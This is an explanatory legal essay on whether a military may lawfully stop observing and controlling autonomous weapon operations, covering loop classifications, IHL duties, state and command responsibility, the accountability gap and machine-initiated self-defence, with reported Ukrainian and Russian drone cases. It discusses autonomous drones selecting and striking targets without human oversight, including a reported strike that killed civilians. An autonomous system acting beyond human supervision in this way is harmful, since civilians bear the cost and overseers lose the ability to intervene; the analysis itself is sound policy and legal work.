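# Can a military lawfully stop watching and controlling its autonomous operations?

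## What it means for a military to withdraw from an autonomous operation

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a human has activated it. Navies have used such systems for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and both armies in the war in Ukraine now fly drones that continue an attack after losing the radio link to the pilot. Suppose a commander activates a group of autonomous drones, assigns them a stretch of road and a type of military truck to attack, and turns to other work. Two hours later the system reports four trucks destroyed. Nobody watched the strikes, and perhaps nobody could have stopped them. Does the law of war allow a military to fight like this, and if so, under what conditions?

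A military withdraws from an autonomous operation when it chooses to stop observing the operation, to give up the means of intervening in it, or both. If a pilot loses the video picture because the enemy jams the radio, the pilot has not withdrawn, since the loss was not a choice. A ministry does withdraw when it orders a drone without an antenna, and so, arguably, does a commander who launches a drone towards a jammer knowing that the link will fail on the way.

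The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war and helps to interpret it, explains why activation carries so much weight in a position paper first published in October 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. After activation, sensors set off the strike. The weapon measures heat, shape, speed or radar emissions, compares them with a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of tank, and applies force when they match. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object triggers a strike, or precisely when and where. This definition takes in a simple landmine. It leaves out a drone that merely steers itself, or that holds on to a target a human has already picked. (Diplomats in the UN talks, who speak of lethal autonomous weapon systems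 or LAWS, have a draft characterisation of their own, most recently from 2026.)

### Observing and intervening

People often use "supervision" for both observation and intervention, which are different things. Observation means that someone receives information about the weapon and its surroundings and pays attention to it. Intervention means that someone can act on that information by cancelling a strike, changing the task or switching the weapon off. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a missile that searches for its own target after launch and that nobody can overrule. Its crew might be able to watch it on radar but unable to do anything. The commander with the closed screen may be in the opposite position. The recall command still works, but the commander has no reason to send it because nobody learns that a bus has stopped beside the trucks.

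Monitoring a weapon has some use even when the crew cannot intervene. A crew that sees one missile go wrong can hold back the next, send help and report what happened. The ability to stop a weapon is less useful if no one can monitor it, but a commander can still call the weapon back if a ceasefire begins or the orders change while it is out.

The power to intervene also comes in degrees. In the JURIST article *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, draws on Amanda Musco Eklund's survey of what contributors to the debate have asked for. Their demands range from an ability to cancel, suspend or modify an attack, to "sufficient time" to intervene, to direct control "at all times". The power to intervene is only nominal if it takes effect too late, as when a switch takes ten seconds to stop a gun that fires after three.

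Supervision is also only one way to control a weapon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, lists it as one of three kinds of control measure. Another kind applies to the weapon itself, and includes fail-safe mechanisms and limits on the type of target and the time and area of operation. The third controls the surroundings, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping them out while it operates. Both of these can work without anyone supervising the weapon. A commander who stops supervising has therefore not given up all control, and much of the legal argument concerns how far a military can rely on limits set beforehand.

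A military can withdraw from an autonomous operation at the start, while it is under way, or at the end. At the start, it may let a machine open the operation, for example by arming a defensive system to begin firing whenever a sensor registers a threat, so that no person decides whether to begin at that moment. While the operation is under way, people may stop watching a weapon they activated themselves, as the commander on the road did. At the end, they may let the machine determine when the task is complete, or keep no means of recalling a weapon that is no longer needed. People may be involved at some stages of an operation and not at others. In the drone operation on the road, a person was involved at the start and, if the commander read the report and acted on it, again after the end.

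### In, on and out of the loop

Most writers classify autonomous weapons by the human's role in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and firing. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a function, then waits for human input before continuing. With a human on the loop, it runs by itself while someone monitors it and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it runs by itself and nobody can intervene.

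Israel's Iron Dome keeps a human in the loop. It detects incoming rockets and predicts their paths, and a person then decides whether to launch an interceptor (The Washington Times, 2024). The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980, can put the human on the loop. According to Horowitz, a person normally controls it directly, but when more missiles or aircraft arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have similar supervised modes. The Harpy, an Israeli munition more than thirty years old, can work with the human out of the loop. It circles over enemy territory until a radar illuminates it, then follows the beam down and destroys the radar. In its fully autonomous mode, it does this without any human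 oversight (Mind Matters, 2023). The Harpy is unusual, because almost all autonomous weapon systems are supervised in real time by human operators who can intervene, and many of those systems stay fixed in one place, according to the ICRC.

The labels are convenient, but they mislead in three ways. First, whether a human is in the loop depends on what the loop includes. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, a guided air-to-air missile. A human is in the loop if it includes the pilot's decision to launch, but not if it covers only the missile's flight to the target. Second, all three labels can apply to the same equipment. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes the legal scholar Brian Cox on a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as its operator prefers. Third, a label based on what the equipment permits doesn't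 describe how people use it. The commander's drones may have a live feed and a working recall command, which would classify them as an on-the-loop system, but while the screen is closed they are out of the loop in every respect that matters to someone on the road.

More seriously, the labels leave out most of what determines the danger. A missile that spends one minute looking for enemy bombers over open sea and a drone that spends six hours looking for trucks in a town are both "out of the loop" if nobody can recall them. But in six hours a market may open, a convoy of refugees may arrive, and soldiers may return the trucks to their civilian owners. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Brennan Deveraux of the US Army War College (2026) therefore proposes replacing sweeping restrictions with planning checklists that record the flight path, the engagement area, how long a system can operate without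 human contact, and the permitted types of target. The checklists should also record the number of engagements, since a weapon that can strike twenty times can repeat a mistake nineteen times before anyone learns of it.

Because the labels are weak, Horowitz would stop talking about loops and speak instead of human judgement before a weapon is used. Deveraux concludes from the same weakness that humans always control such weapons, since they design them, give them their missions and determine when and where to use them. This is a fair correction to the picture of a robot at large, but it defines control too broadly. If launching a weapon is enough to control it, the missile over the sea and the drone in the town are equally under control, and the word does not distinguish them.

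### The rules on attacks

A commander who withdraws must comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict. IHL governs how parties fight, regardless of who started the war, and does not mention autonomous weapons by name. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature. Others become targets only through their location, purpose or use. For example, a civilian truck is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but not while it carries fleeing civilians.

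Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the attacker could reasonably foresee when launching the attack, including indirect harm such as the effects of losing a power supply. The number of civilians near a target depends on the place and the hour, which the user of an autonomous weapon may not know in advance.

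Precautions in attack are the practical steps that go with both duties. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give civilians effective warning where circumstances permit. They must also, so far as feasible, call off or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This standard is hard to apply to a commander who has stopped watching the operation. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A broader duty of constant care to spare civilians covers military operations as a whole, including the moment of firing.

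Most of these duties apply to an "attack", which the treaty defines as any act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Shooting down an incoming aircraft is therefore an attack. Lawyers disagree on whether autonomous drones that destroy four trucks have carried out one attack or four. They also disagree on whether an attack begins when the commander activates the drones or when each drone matches a truck to its target profile. The ICRC argues that each engagement is a separate attack and that each begins at activation. On that view, the commander has to judge, before leaving, every strike the drones might carry out across the whole area and for the whole time they are active.

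Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Protocol. The United States, Israel, Türkiye, India and Pakistan are not, so on these points they are bound only by customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law. The ICRC's study of customary law lists a counterpart to each of the duties above: Rules 1 and 7 for distinction, Rule 14 for proportionality, and Rules 15 to 21 for precautions. States inside and outside the treaty thus share the core duties, but the United States has criticised the study's method, and a state outside the treaty has more room to argue about the exact extent of a duty. States and lawyers openly disagree about whether IHL also contains a general duty of human control.

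### Why militaries withdraw

Jamming is the most pressing reason. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and both armies in Ukraine have become very good at breaking it. Hunder (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that by November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of systems that lock onto the image of a target and keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact, and had put some of them into thousands of drones. One pilot said that a strike 20 kilometres away, on what looked like a Russian tank, could not have succeeded without such a system. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that such guidance raises the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80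 per cent, so that one or two drones can often do what would otherwise take eight or nine. A human has still picked the target, so on the ICRC's definition these are not autonomous weapon systems, but after losing contact the pilot can no longer see the target or turn the drone away.

Some weapons go a step further and also choose the target. The Bumblebee drones of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade can pick out a target from a stored database, lock onto it and guide themselves to the strike, with or without a pilot and under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview on drone autonomy. Russia has built a version of its Molniya attack drone that goes further still. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes it as carrying only a camera and an onboard computer, with no control antenna. This leaves Ukraine no link to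 jam or signal to detect, but it also means that the Russian military has withdrawn by design from both observation and intervention, since it cannot watch the drone or call it back.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian specialists and officials examined the wreckage. They found no antennas, a small commercial computer loaded with images of the terrain, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. They believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that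 the drone then picks the final target there, such as a propane tank. Reporters saw two drones of this type, but the published account does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. If the Ukrainian reconstruction is right, "out of the loop" describes the attack poorly, because a person chose the petrol station and left the drone to select what to hit there.

Speed is an older reason for militaries to withdraw. Ships have used the Phalanx's automatic mode because a missile may leave too little time for a person to respond, and Horowitz notes that the gun has recently defended US vessels in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles. ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021) raised the possibility that defeating a swarm of small drones would one day require faster decisions than one person can make.

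A shortage of skilled pilots is another reason for a military to withdraw, since they take time to train and are often missing where an army needs them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone developer The Fourth Law, told the BBC in late 2025, for *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, that a soldier would soon only have to press a button in a smartphone app, and the drone would find the target, drop its explosives, assess the damage and fly home. Azhnyuk, who sells such technology, expected thousands of these systems by the end of 2026. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said at the time that none existed yet but that development was nearly complete. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has confirmed that by the summer of 2026 Ukraine was testing drones in Crimea that select targets on their own.

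Militaries also have practical reasons to stay connected to their autonomous weapons. In Russian trials, autonomous final guidance made Lancet drones less accurate against moving, camouflaged targets, according to Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026). A Ukrainian maker of remotely controlled machine guns told the BBC that its weapons detect and track people automatically but have no automatic firing option, because the two armies may wear the same uniform and the gun might shoot Ukrainian soldiers.

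## The responsibility of the state and its commanders

The common assurance that the military remains responsible for every autonomous operation, whether or not anyone watched it, is largely true of the state. It is much less certain for individual commanders, because criminal responsibility depends on what a person knew and intended, and a commander who has stopped watching may have known very little.

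A state must answer for an operation it is responsible for if the operation broke the law, but not every civilian death means the law was broken.

### How a machine's strike becomes the state's act

The general rules come from the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of lawyers that codifies international law. Its articles on state responsibility are not a treaty, but most lawyers treat them as customary law, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) note in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The articles therefore also apply to states that never joined Additional Protocol I. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

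Article 4 attributes the conduct of all state organs, at every rank, to the state. An army is an organ, so a corporal's conduct counts as much as a general's. Conduct still counts under Article 7 when the person exceeds their authority or disobeys instructions, provided they act in an official capacity. A commander who sends drones down a road that headquarters had put off limits is still acting for the state.

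The law of war has an older version of this rule. Article 3 of Hague Convention IV of 1907 makes a warring party responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeats both points, and the rule is also customary, so it binds the United States and Israel too. Diakonia's *state responsibility international law*, a guide from a Swedish aid organisation, concludes that soldiers in wartime can never act in a private capacity, and that their state is responsible even for serious crimes they commit on leave. On that reading, a state has fewer grounds to deny responsibility for a soldier's acts in wartime than for an official's acts in peacetime.

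All these rules concern the conduct of people and institutions, not drones. According to the Commission's commentary, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state can act only through human beings, so an "act of the State" must involve something that a person or group did or failed to do. An event counts against the state if it is "sufficiently connected" to that conduct. When a drone destroys a truck, the strike is the event, and the human conduct includes buying and testing the drone, loading its target profiles, activating it, and deciding not to watch it. In the same way, a shell that lands on a house is the act of the gun crew's state, even though the crew could not steer the shell after firing it.

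A drone differs from a shell because it selects its target after launch. Bo and colleagues list as an open question whether this mixture of human conduct and machine behaviour affects attribution. To escape responsibility, a state would have to argue that the machine's selection breaks the link between the strike and the people who activated the weapon. That argument looks weak, since the military activated the weapon so that it would select targets. It would also be odd for a state to be responsible for a soldier who defied a direct order but not for a machine that departed from its program.

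A claimant does not have to find one guilty person. The International Law Commission treats the state as a single legal person, so the conduct of a ministry, a test centre and a drone crew all counts as the state's. Conduct includes omissions as well as actions. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its waters and did not warn other states. Failing to watch a weapon can therefore be the conduct of a state, but it is wrongful only if some rule required the state to watch.

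### Malfunctions and hacking

Attribution is the easier half of the test, and most disputes would concern breach. Suppose a drone destroys a bus because its camera failed. In a 2021 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland had argued in 2017 that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those caused by malfunction. The two positions are closer than they look, because Switzerland was referring to acts that are already unlawful, and the United States denied only that a malfunction by itself makes an act unlawful.

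Whether a state must be at fault to be responsible depends on the rule it is accused of breaking, because the articles on state responsibility contain no general requirement of fault and no presumption either way. Additional Protocol I forbids making civilians "the object of attack", which some lawyers take to cover only deliberate attacks. The ban on indiscriminate attacks has no such wording, and an attacker who is reckless or indifferent about whether a target is civilian may breach it. Proportionality depends on the harm the attacker expected, so harm that nobody could have expected does not breach it. Whether an attacker has breached the duty to take precautions depends on how much care the attacker took.

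If the military had tested the drone in similar conditions and maintained it properly, the destruction of the bus was probably an accident. If the crew knew that dust blinded the camera and launched the drone in a dust storm, the state probably breached its duty to take precautions. No agreed failure rate separates an accident from a breach. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate, and suggest that the answer depends on the context and on how similar weapons perform.

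"Normal accident" theory holds that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. A military that launches thousands of drones can therefore expect some of them to fail, even if it cannot know which. This undermines the excuse a state might draw from the theory, that a particular accident was inevitable.

A state might also plead force majeure under Article 23 of the Commission's articles. It would have to show that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made compliance materially impossible. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation, alone or in combination with other factors, or if the state had assumed the risk. A state whose military removed a drone's receiver would therefore struggle to use its inability to call the drone back as an excuse. Even if the plea succeeds, the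 state may still have to compensate for the loss.

Hacking can change who is responsible for a strike. If enemy hackers take control of the drones and steer them into a market, the strike is attributed to the hackers, and their state answers for it if they belong to its forces or act under its direction. The state that launched the drones may still have to answer for its own omission, for instance if it knew that outsiders could take over the control link and did nothing. By contrast, an enemy that feeds a drone a false position has not taken command of it, and the drone is still carrying out the operation its owner began. The owner would then have to show that it took feasible precautions against tricks it could have expected.

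### Mistakes of fact

If a commander attacks a truck after careful checks and later learns that it was carrying families, the attack does not automatically breach IHL. Many lawyers apply the "reasonable commander" standard, judging the commander by what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances with the information reasonably available at the time. The exact standard is disputed, and some scholars would require the attacker to be reasonably convinced that a person is a combatant.

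The standard assumes that someone held a belief about the target. If a drone's software classifies a bus as a military truck, nobody holds a belief about that bus. The commander believes only that these drones could tell buses from trucks on this road for the next two hours. To judge whether the mistake was reasonable, a court would have to examine the basis for that belief, such as test results, the weather forecast and intelligence about the traffic.

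The drones were sending pictures when the commander closed the screen, so information about the bus was arguably available and the commander declined it. It is hard to see why a standard that protects people who lacked information should also protect those who refused it. The commander has a better argument if watching was not feasible, for example because the enemy was jamming the link or another battle needed the crew's attention.

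Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to presume that a person or object is civilian when in doubt, although not all states accept this presumption as customary law, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers it. A machine does not doubt in the ordinary sense, but it may produce a confidence score, and someone has to set the score at which it attacks. An engineer who sets the threshold at 70 per cent has in effect decided how much doubt the military will tolerate in every later strike. A court could reasonably treat this setting as part of the state's conduct and ask whether it was careful enough.

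### Contractors and coalition partners

Private companies write much of the software in these weapons. Selling code to a state does not make a company part of it, and under Article 8 the company's conduct counts as the state's only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under the state's direction or control. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the dependence of the contras, a rebel force, on American support was not enough to attribute all their conduct to the United States. A defence ministry might therefore blame a faulty target recogniser on the company that wrote it.

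This would not help the state much, because the soldiers who used the software belong to it. Bo and colleagues describe other ways in which the state may be responsible. If the company developed an inherently indiscriminate weapon as part of a state project, the company's conduct may be attributable to the state. If the ministry bought the weapon without a proper legal review, the state breached its duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Bo and colleagues do not count that duty as customary, so on their view it binds only parties to the treaty. Where company staff also operate the weapon, Article 5 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers them if the law empowers them to exercise governmental authority. The ICRC likewise includes some private military and security companies among the groups whose respect for IHL is the state's responsibility.

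When a coalition partner is involved, responsibility depends largely on what the partner supplied. If it places a drone unit at another state's disposal, and the unit exercises that state's authority, Article 6 attributes the unit's conduct to the borrowing state. If it only sells the drones, the state that uses them is responsible for the strikes. The seller is responsible under Article 16 only if it helped with knowledge of the circumstances of the wrongful act. Lawyers disagree about whether the seller must also have intended to assist the breach or whether a material contribution is enough. Where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state can pursue each of them under Article 47 but cannot recover more than it lost.

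### What the state owes

A state that has committed a breach must stop it, if it is continuing, and make full reparation. The International Law Commission lists three forms of reparation: restitution, which restores the earlier situation; compensation, for damage that can be valued in money; and satisfaction, such as an apology. Restitution cannot bring back passengers killed on a bus, so reparation for their deaths would consist mainly of money and an acknowledgement of the breach.

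The duty to stop a continuing breach matters particularly to a military that has withdrawn. Suppose headquarters discovers after the first strike that the drones are attacking buses. The military must recall them if it can. If it kept no means of doing so, it cannot perform this duty, and each later strike adds to the damage it must pay for.

Reparation is harder to obtain than these rules suggest. They mainly govern claims between states. When a breach concerns the international community as a whole, uninjured states may also demand reparation on behalf of the victims, but whether the victims can claim it themselves depends on rules outside the articles. States may also pay without admitting a breach, as the United States did after its navy shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. A failure in peacetime, such as neglecting to train drone crews in the law, rarely leads to a claim unless it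 contributes to an unlawful attack, because until then no other state has been injured.

### Liability afterwards and supervision beforehand

Even if a state must answer for every operation, it does not follow that it must supervise every operation. A dog owner may likewise have to pay for every bite without having a duty to watch the dog all day. The Commission's articles contain secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible for a breach and what it then owes. The duties a state can breach come from primary rules, such as those on distinction and precautions. Roberto Ago, who designed the basic structure of the articles, insisted on keeping the two kinds of rules apart. Any duty to supervise must therefore come from a primary rule, and the articles determine only the consequences of breaching it.

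A military's willingness to pay for whatever goes wrong does not permit it to stop watching. If the duty to take precautions requires someone to watch a particular attack, the state breaches that duty when nobody does. The state may breach the duty even if the attack harms no one, because the Commission's articles do not make damage a general condition of responsibility.

A more careful argument that responsibility requires supervision starts from human judgement. The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks must judge whether those attacks are lawful, and that they remain accountable for those judgements. States in the UN talks have agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. The argument concludes that people must keep control, because they can fairly be held accountable only for what they control.

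The premise about fairness is persuasive for criminal punishment, but much less so for state liability, because states have to answer even for soldiers who disobey them. Even in criminal law, it shows only that the accused must have had enough control at some point. A commander who sets narrow limits and then launches has exercised some control, and whether it was enough depends on the weapon and the place. Liability does give a state a practical reason to supervise if it expects to pay for mistakes, but that reason is weak if nobody can bring a claim.

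### Commanders and their subordinates

International law can also punish individuals. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. At first sight, it seems to suit a commander who leaves a weapon to operate unsupervised. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to require their commanders to prevent breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them. Under Article 86(2), superiors do not escape responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it, and did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it.

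Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a military commander can be convicted for a similar failure. The commander must have had effective command and control over the forces that committed the crime. The commander must also have known, or "should have known", about the crime and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it or to refer it for investigation. "Should have known" is a low standard, close to negligence. Civilian superiors, such as ministers, have more protection because they must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

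The doctrine does not fit well when the supposed subordinate is a machine. Some scholars argue that a commander is to an autonomous weapon roughly what he is to a soldier, and so should answer for failing to prevent the weapon's "crimes". But Article 87 covers only members of the armed forces and other persons under the commander's control. A crime also requires a state of mind, which a drone does not have in law, and the ICC can try only natural persons. Nor does the duty to punish make sense for a drone, since the most a commander can do is withdraw it from service.

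Treating the machine as a subordinate could even give commanders a reason to stop watching it. Bo and colleagues cite the lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who argue that a commander keeps effective control over an autonomous weapon by monitoring it constantly in real time and being able to correct it or abort its operation. If effective control depends on watching, a commander who stops watching may lose it, and one of the conditions for conviction would then be missing. A court could avoid this result by basing effective control on whether the commander was able to watch, even if the commander didn't.

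Commanders can still be held responsible in the usual way for the conduct of the people who operate autonomous weapons. If drone operators deliberately attack a village, and their colonel has read reports of earlier attacks and does nothing, the colonel can be liable even though machines carried out every strike. Article 86(2) is also broader than the Rome Statute, because it covers breaches as well as crimes and allows for disciplinary as well as penal responsibility. A colonel who knows that crews carelessly skip their target checks may therefore face discipline even if no crew member has committed a war crime.

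A senior commander is hard to convict when the subordinates were merely careless. Article 28 allows a court to convict a senior commander for negligent supervision only if a subordinate committed a crime, and the crime of attacking civilians requires intent. If no operator intended to hit the bus, there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

### When commanders are liable for their own conduct

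Prosecutors could instead charge the commander who launched the drones with committing the crime directly. They would have to prove a mental element, which the two main treaties define differently. Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, the perpetrator must have acted "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary takes this to include recklessness, which means foreseeing a possible result and accepting it, and international tribunals have agreed. The Rome Statute requires that the attacker acted "intentionally", and its Article 30 sets a general standard of "intent and knowledge". Under that article, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

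The table applies these standards to the drones on the road, assuming that they destroy a bus and kill its passengers.

| The commander's state of mind | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Programs the drones to attack buses | War crime | War crime |
| Wants to hit trucks, but is virtually certain that the drones will attack buses too | War crime | War crime |
| Knows that the drones may well attack a bus, and accepts this | War crime on the ICRC's reading | Disputed; many scholars say no |
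| Never asks whether the drones can recognise a bus | No war crime | No war crime |
| Could not have foreseen the failure | No war crime | No war crime |

The disputed row matters most for withdrawal, because a commander who stops watching usually takes a risk without wanting civilians to die. A national court that accepts recklessness might convict this commander, while the ICC might acquit on the same facts. The ICC could also convict if, as some lawyers think, the Rome Statute covers *dolus eventualis*, a continental European legal concept that applies when someone foresees a harmful result and reconciles themselves to it.

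A mistake of fact also works differently in criminal law. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, it excludes responsibility only if it negates the mental element that the crime requires. If that element is intent, even an unreasonable mistake may negate it. A commander who honestly but unreasonably believed that the drones could recognise buses did not intend to attack one, but the state may still have breached its duty to take precautions.

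The law does not clearly make failing to watch a war crime in itself. Article 86(1) of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. The negotiators of the Rome Statute considered a general rule on omissions but dropped it because they could not agree on its requirements. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law contains such a rule. Neither the Protocol nor the Statute makes it a war crime merely to neglect precautions. A court can treat the neglect only as evidence that the accused meant to attack civilians.

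The prosecution's case would be strongest against a commander who saw the bus on the screen, had time to abort the strike and deliberately let it continue. It would be weaker against one who heard an alarm and left the screen closed, although a court might infer that the commander suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. If the commander had closed the screen at the start and received no warning, a charge based on the omission alone would probably fail. Bo and colleagues warn that an autonomous weapon might enable its user to conceal intent or knowledge, and deliberately not watching would make that easier.

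Prosecutors may therefore do better to charge the commander for the launch. Activating the drones is an action, so a court need not decide whether international law punishes omissions. Suppose the commander knew that buses used the road, that the drones sometimes confused them with trucks and that nobody would be watching. The decision not to watch then becomes part of the risk the commander took at launch, although the problem of recklessness remains.

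Developers are even harder to convict. Under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime, including by providing the means, can be liable only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who wrote careless code had no such purpose. A war crime also requires a connection to an armed conflict, which is hard to show if the engineer wrote the code years before the war.

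### The accountability gap

*Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, drew on these difficulties to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that a robot could kill civilians in a way that would be a crime if a soldier did it, yet no one might be punishable. The robot cannot form criminal intent. The operator and the commander may not have intended or foreseen the particular attack, and command responsibility does not apply because the robot is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. Programmers and manufacturers are too remote from the attack. Victims who sue for damages may find that the military and its contractors are immune, or that they cannot prove a defect in a complex system. The report concluded that if no one could be held responsible, the law would neither deter future harm nor give victims justice.

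Comparing an autonomous weapon with a soldier is misleading in the case of genuine accidents. A soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian commits a crime because of the intent. A drone that misidentifies a bus is more like a shell that misses, and the law has never treated every stray shell as a crime. This argument is less convincing when a military has stopped watching and controlling its weapons. People who fight in person make many separate decisions during an operation, and a court can examine each of them for intent. An autonomous operation may leave the court only the decision to launch. As weapons operate for longer and choose among more targets, that decision becomes weaker evidence of what the commander intended in any particular strike.

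Another reply is that disciplinary and ordinary military law does not always require intent. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and lawyer, asked in the title of a 2016 article whether the concern was "much ado about nothing". US military law punishes dereliction of duty, including through neglect, and defines simple negligence as "the absence of due care". Bo and colleagues add that some countries criminalise certain war crimes even when they are committed negligently, and that others use administrative penalties. Soldiers' immunity from prosecution for killing in war covers only acts that comply with IHL, so it need not protect a soldier who carelessly breaches IHL.

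In principle, disciplinary law fills much of the gap. A commander who ignores the weapon's manual and leaves the drones running beyond their permitted time can be punished without proof of intent. But the military that decides whether to prosecute may also have ordered its crews not to watch. If its procedures allowed the commander to stop watching, the commander has not disobeyed them, and the military is unlikely to prosecute the people who wrote them. The penalties may also seem light to the families of the dead.

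In many cases, state liability does not depend on proving intent. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed developing it into a law of "war torts", which would make states answer for serious violations of IHL even when no individual is criminally guilty. Crootof compares this with the way industrial accidents encouraged the growth of modern tort law, under which people claim damages for harm. Claims would be against the institution that chose the weapon, tested it and decided how closely to supervise it. This would not satisfy those who think a person should be punished for a wrongful death, and victims would still need access to a court or commission.

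The gap in responsibility is therefore real, but narrower than the term suggests. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon to murder civilians is as guilty as one who uses a rifle, and the state is responsible for unlawful attacks whether or not it can identify a culprit. However, international criminal law often does not cover careless or reckless use. That problem is older than autonomous weapons, but withdrawing supervision makes it worse, because a commander who does not watch gains less of the knowledge that a conviction requires.

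Withdrawal can also destroy evidence. Bo and colleagues note that digital logs might make it easier to trace an unlawful strike to the people behind it, though opaque software may make the strike harder to explain. But a drone without a radio link that explodes on its target sends back no record, so investigators may have only the wreckage, as did the Ukrainian specialists who examined the Molniya after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. If their reconstruction is right, Russia is responsible for any breach, because its forces sent the drone. To convict the operator, a prosecutor would also need to know who programmed the flight to the petrol station and what that person expected the drone to find there.

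## Handing the start of an operation to a machine

A machine can start an operation by opening hostilities, in response to what its sensors register as an attack on the country, or by launching an attack in a war that people have already begun. The UN Charter governs the opening of hostilities and IHL governs attacks during the war, and a state can comply with one body of law and break the other.

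### Opening hostilities

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to use force against each other. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice confirmed that customary law also requires the response to be necessary and proportionate. A response is necessary if the state has no adequate peaceful way to stop the attack. Proportionality here compares the whole response with the attack or, on another view, with what it takes to end the attack. This differs from proportionality in IHL.

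Before it responds, a state must therefore correctly establish that an attack has happened (or is imminent, for those who accept that a state may act before it is attacked), who carried it out, and that only force will stop it. The Court applied these conditions strictly in the Oil Platforms case of 2003. The United States had destroyed Iranian platforms in the Gulf after a missile struck one ship and a mine struck another. The Court held that the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for those attacks, and called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective". Lawyers still disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can excuse a state, but a government whose computer misread a radar echo would struggle to justify its use of force under the Court's standard.

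None of these rules requires a head of government to decide at the moment of response, so a response is not unlawful merely because it is automatic. Governments routinely authorise their forces in advance to answer an attack. The best-known description of necessity, which US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837, even includes the words "no moment for deliberation".

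Whether a machine can lawfully start a response depends largely on what the response does. A ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile uses force only against the missile and stops when the missile is gone. If the sensors are right, there is little doubt that the force is necessary. Bombing the base that launched the missile would require far more information, including who gave the order, whether the launch was an accident and whether the attack was already over. Sensors can measure the missile's trajectory, but the other facts have to come from intelligence and diplomacy, which take hours or days. A counterstrike usually doesn't have to be launched within seconds, unless the state expects to lose the means of striking back.

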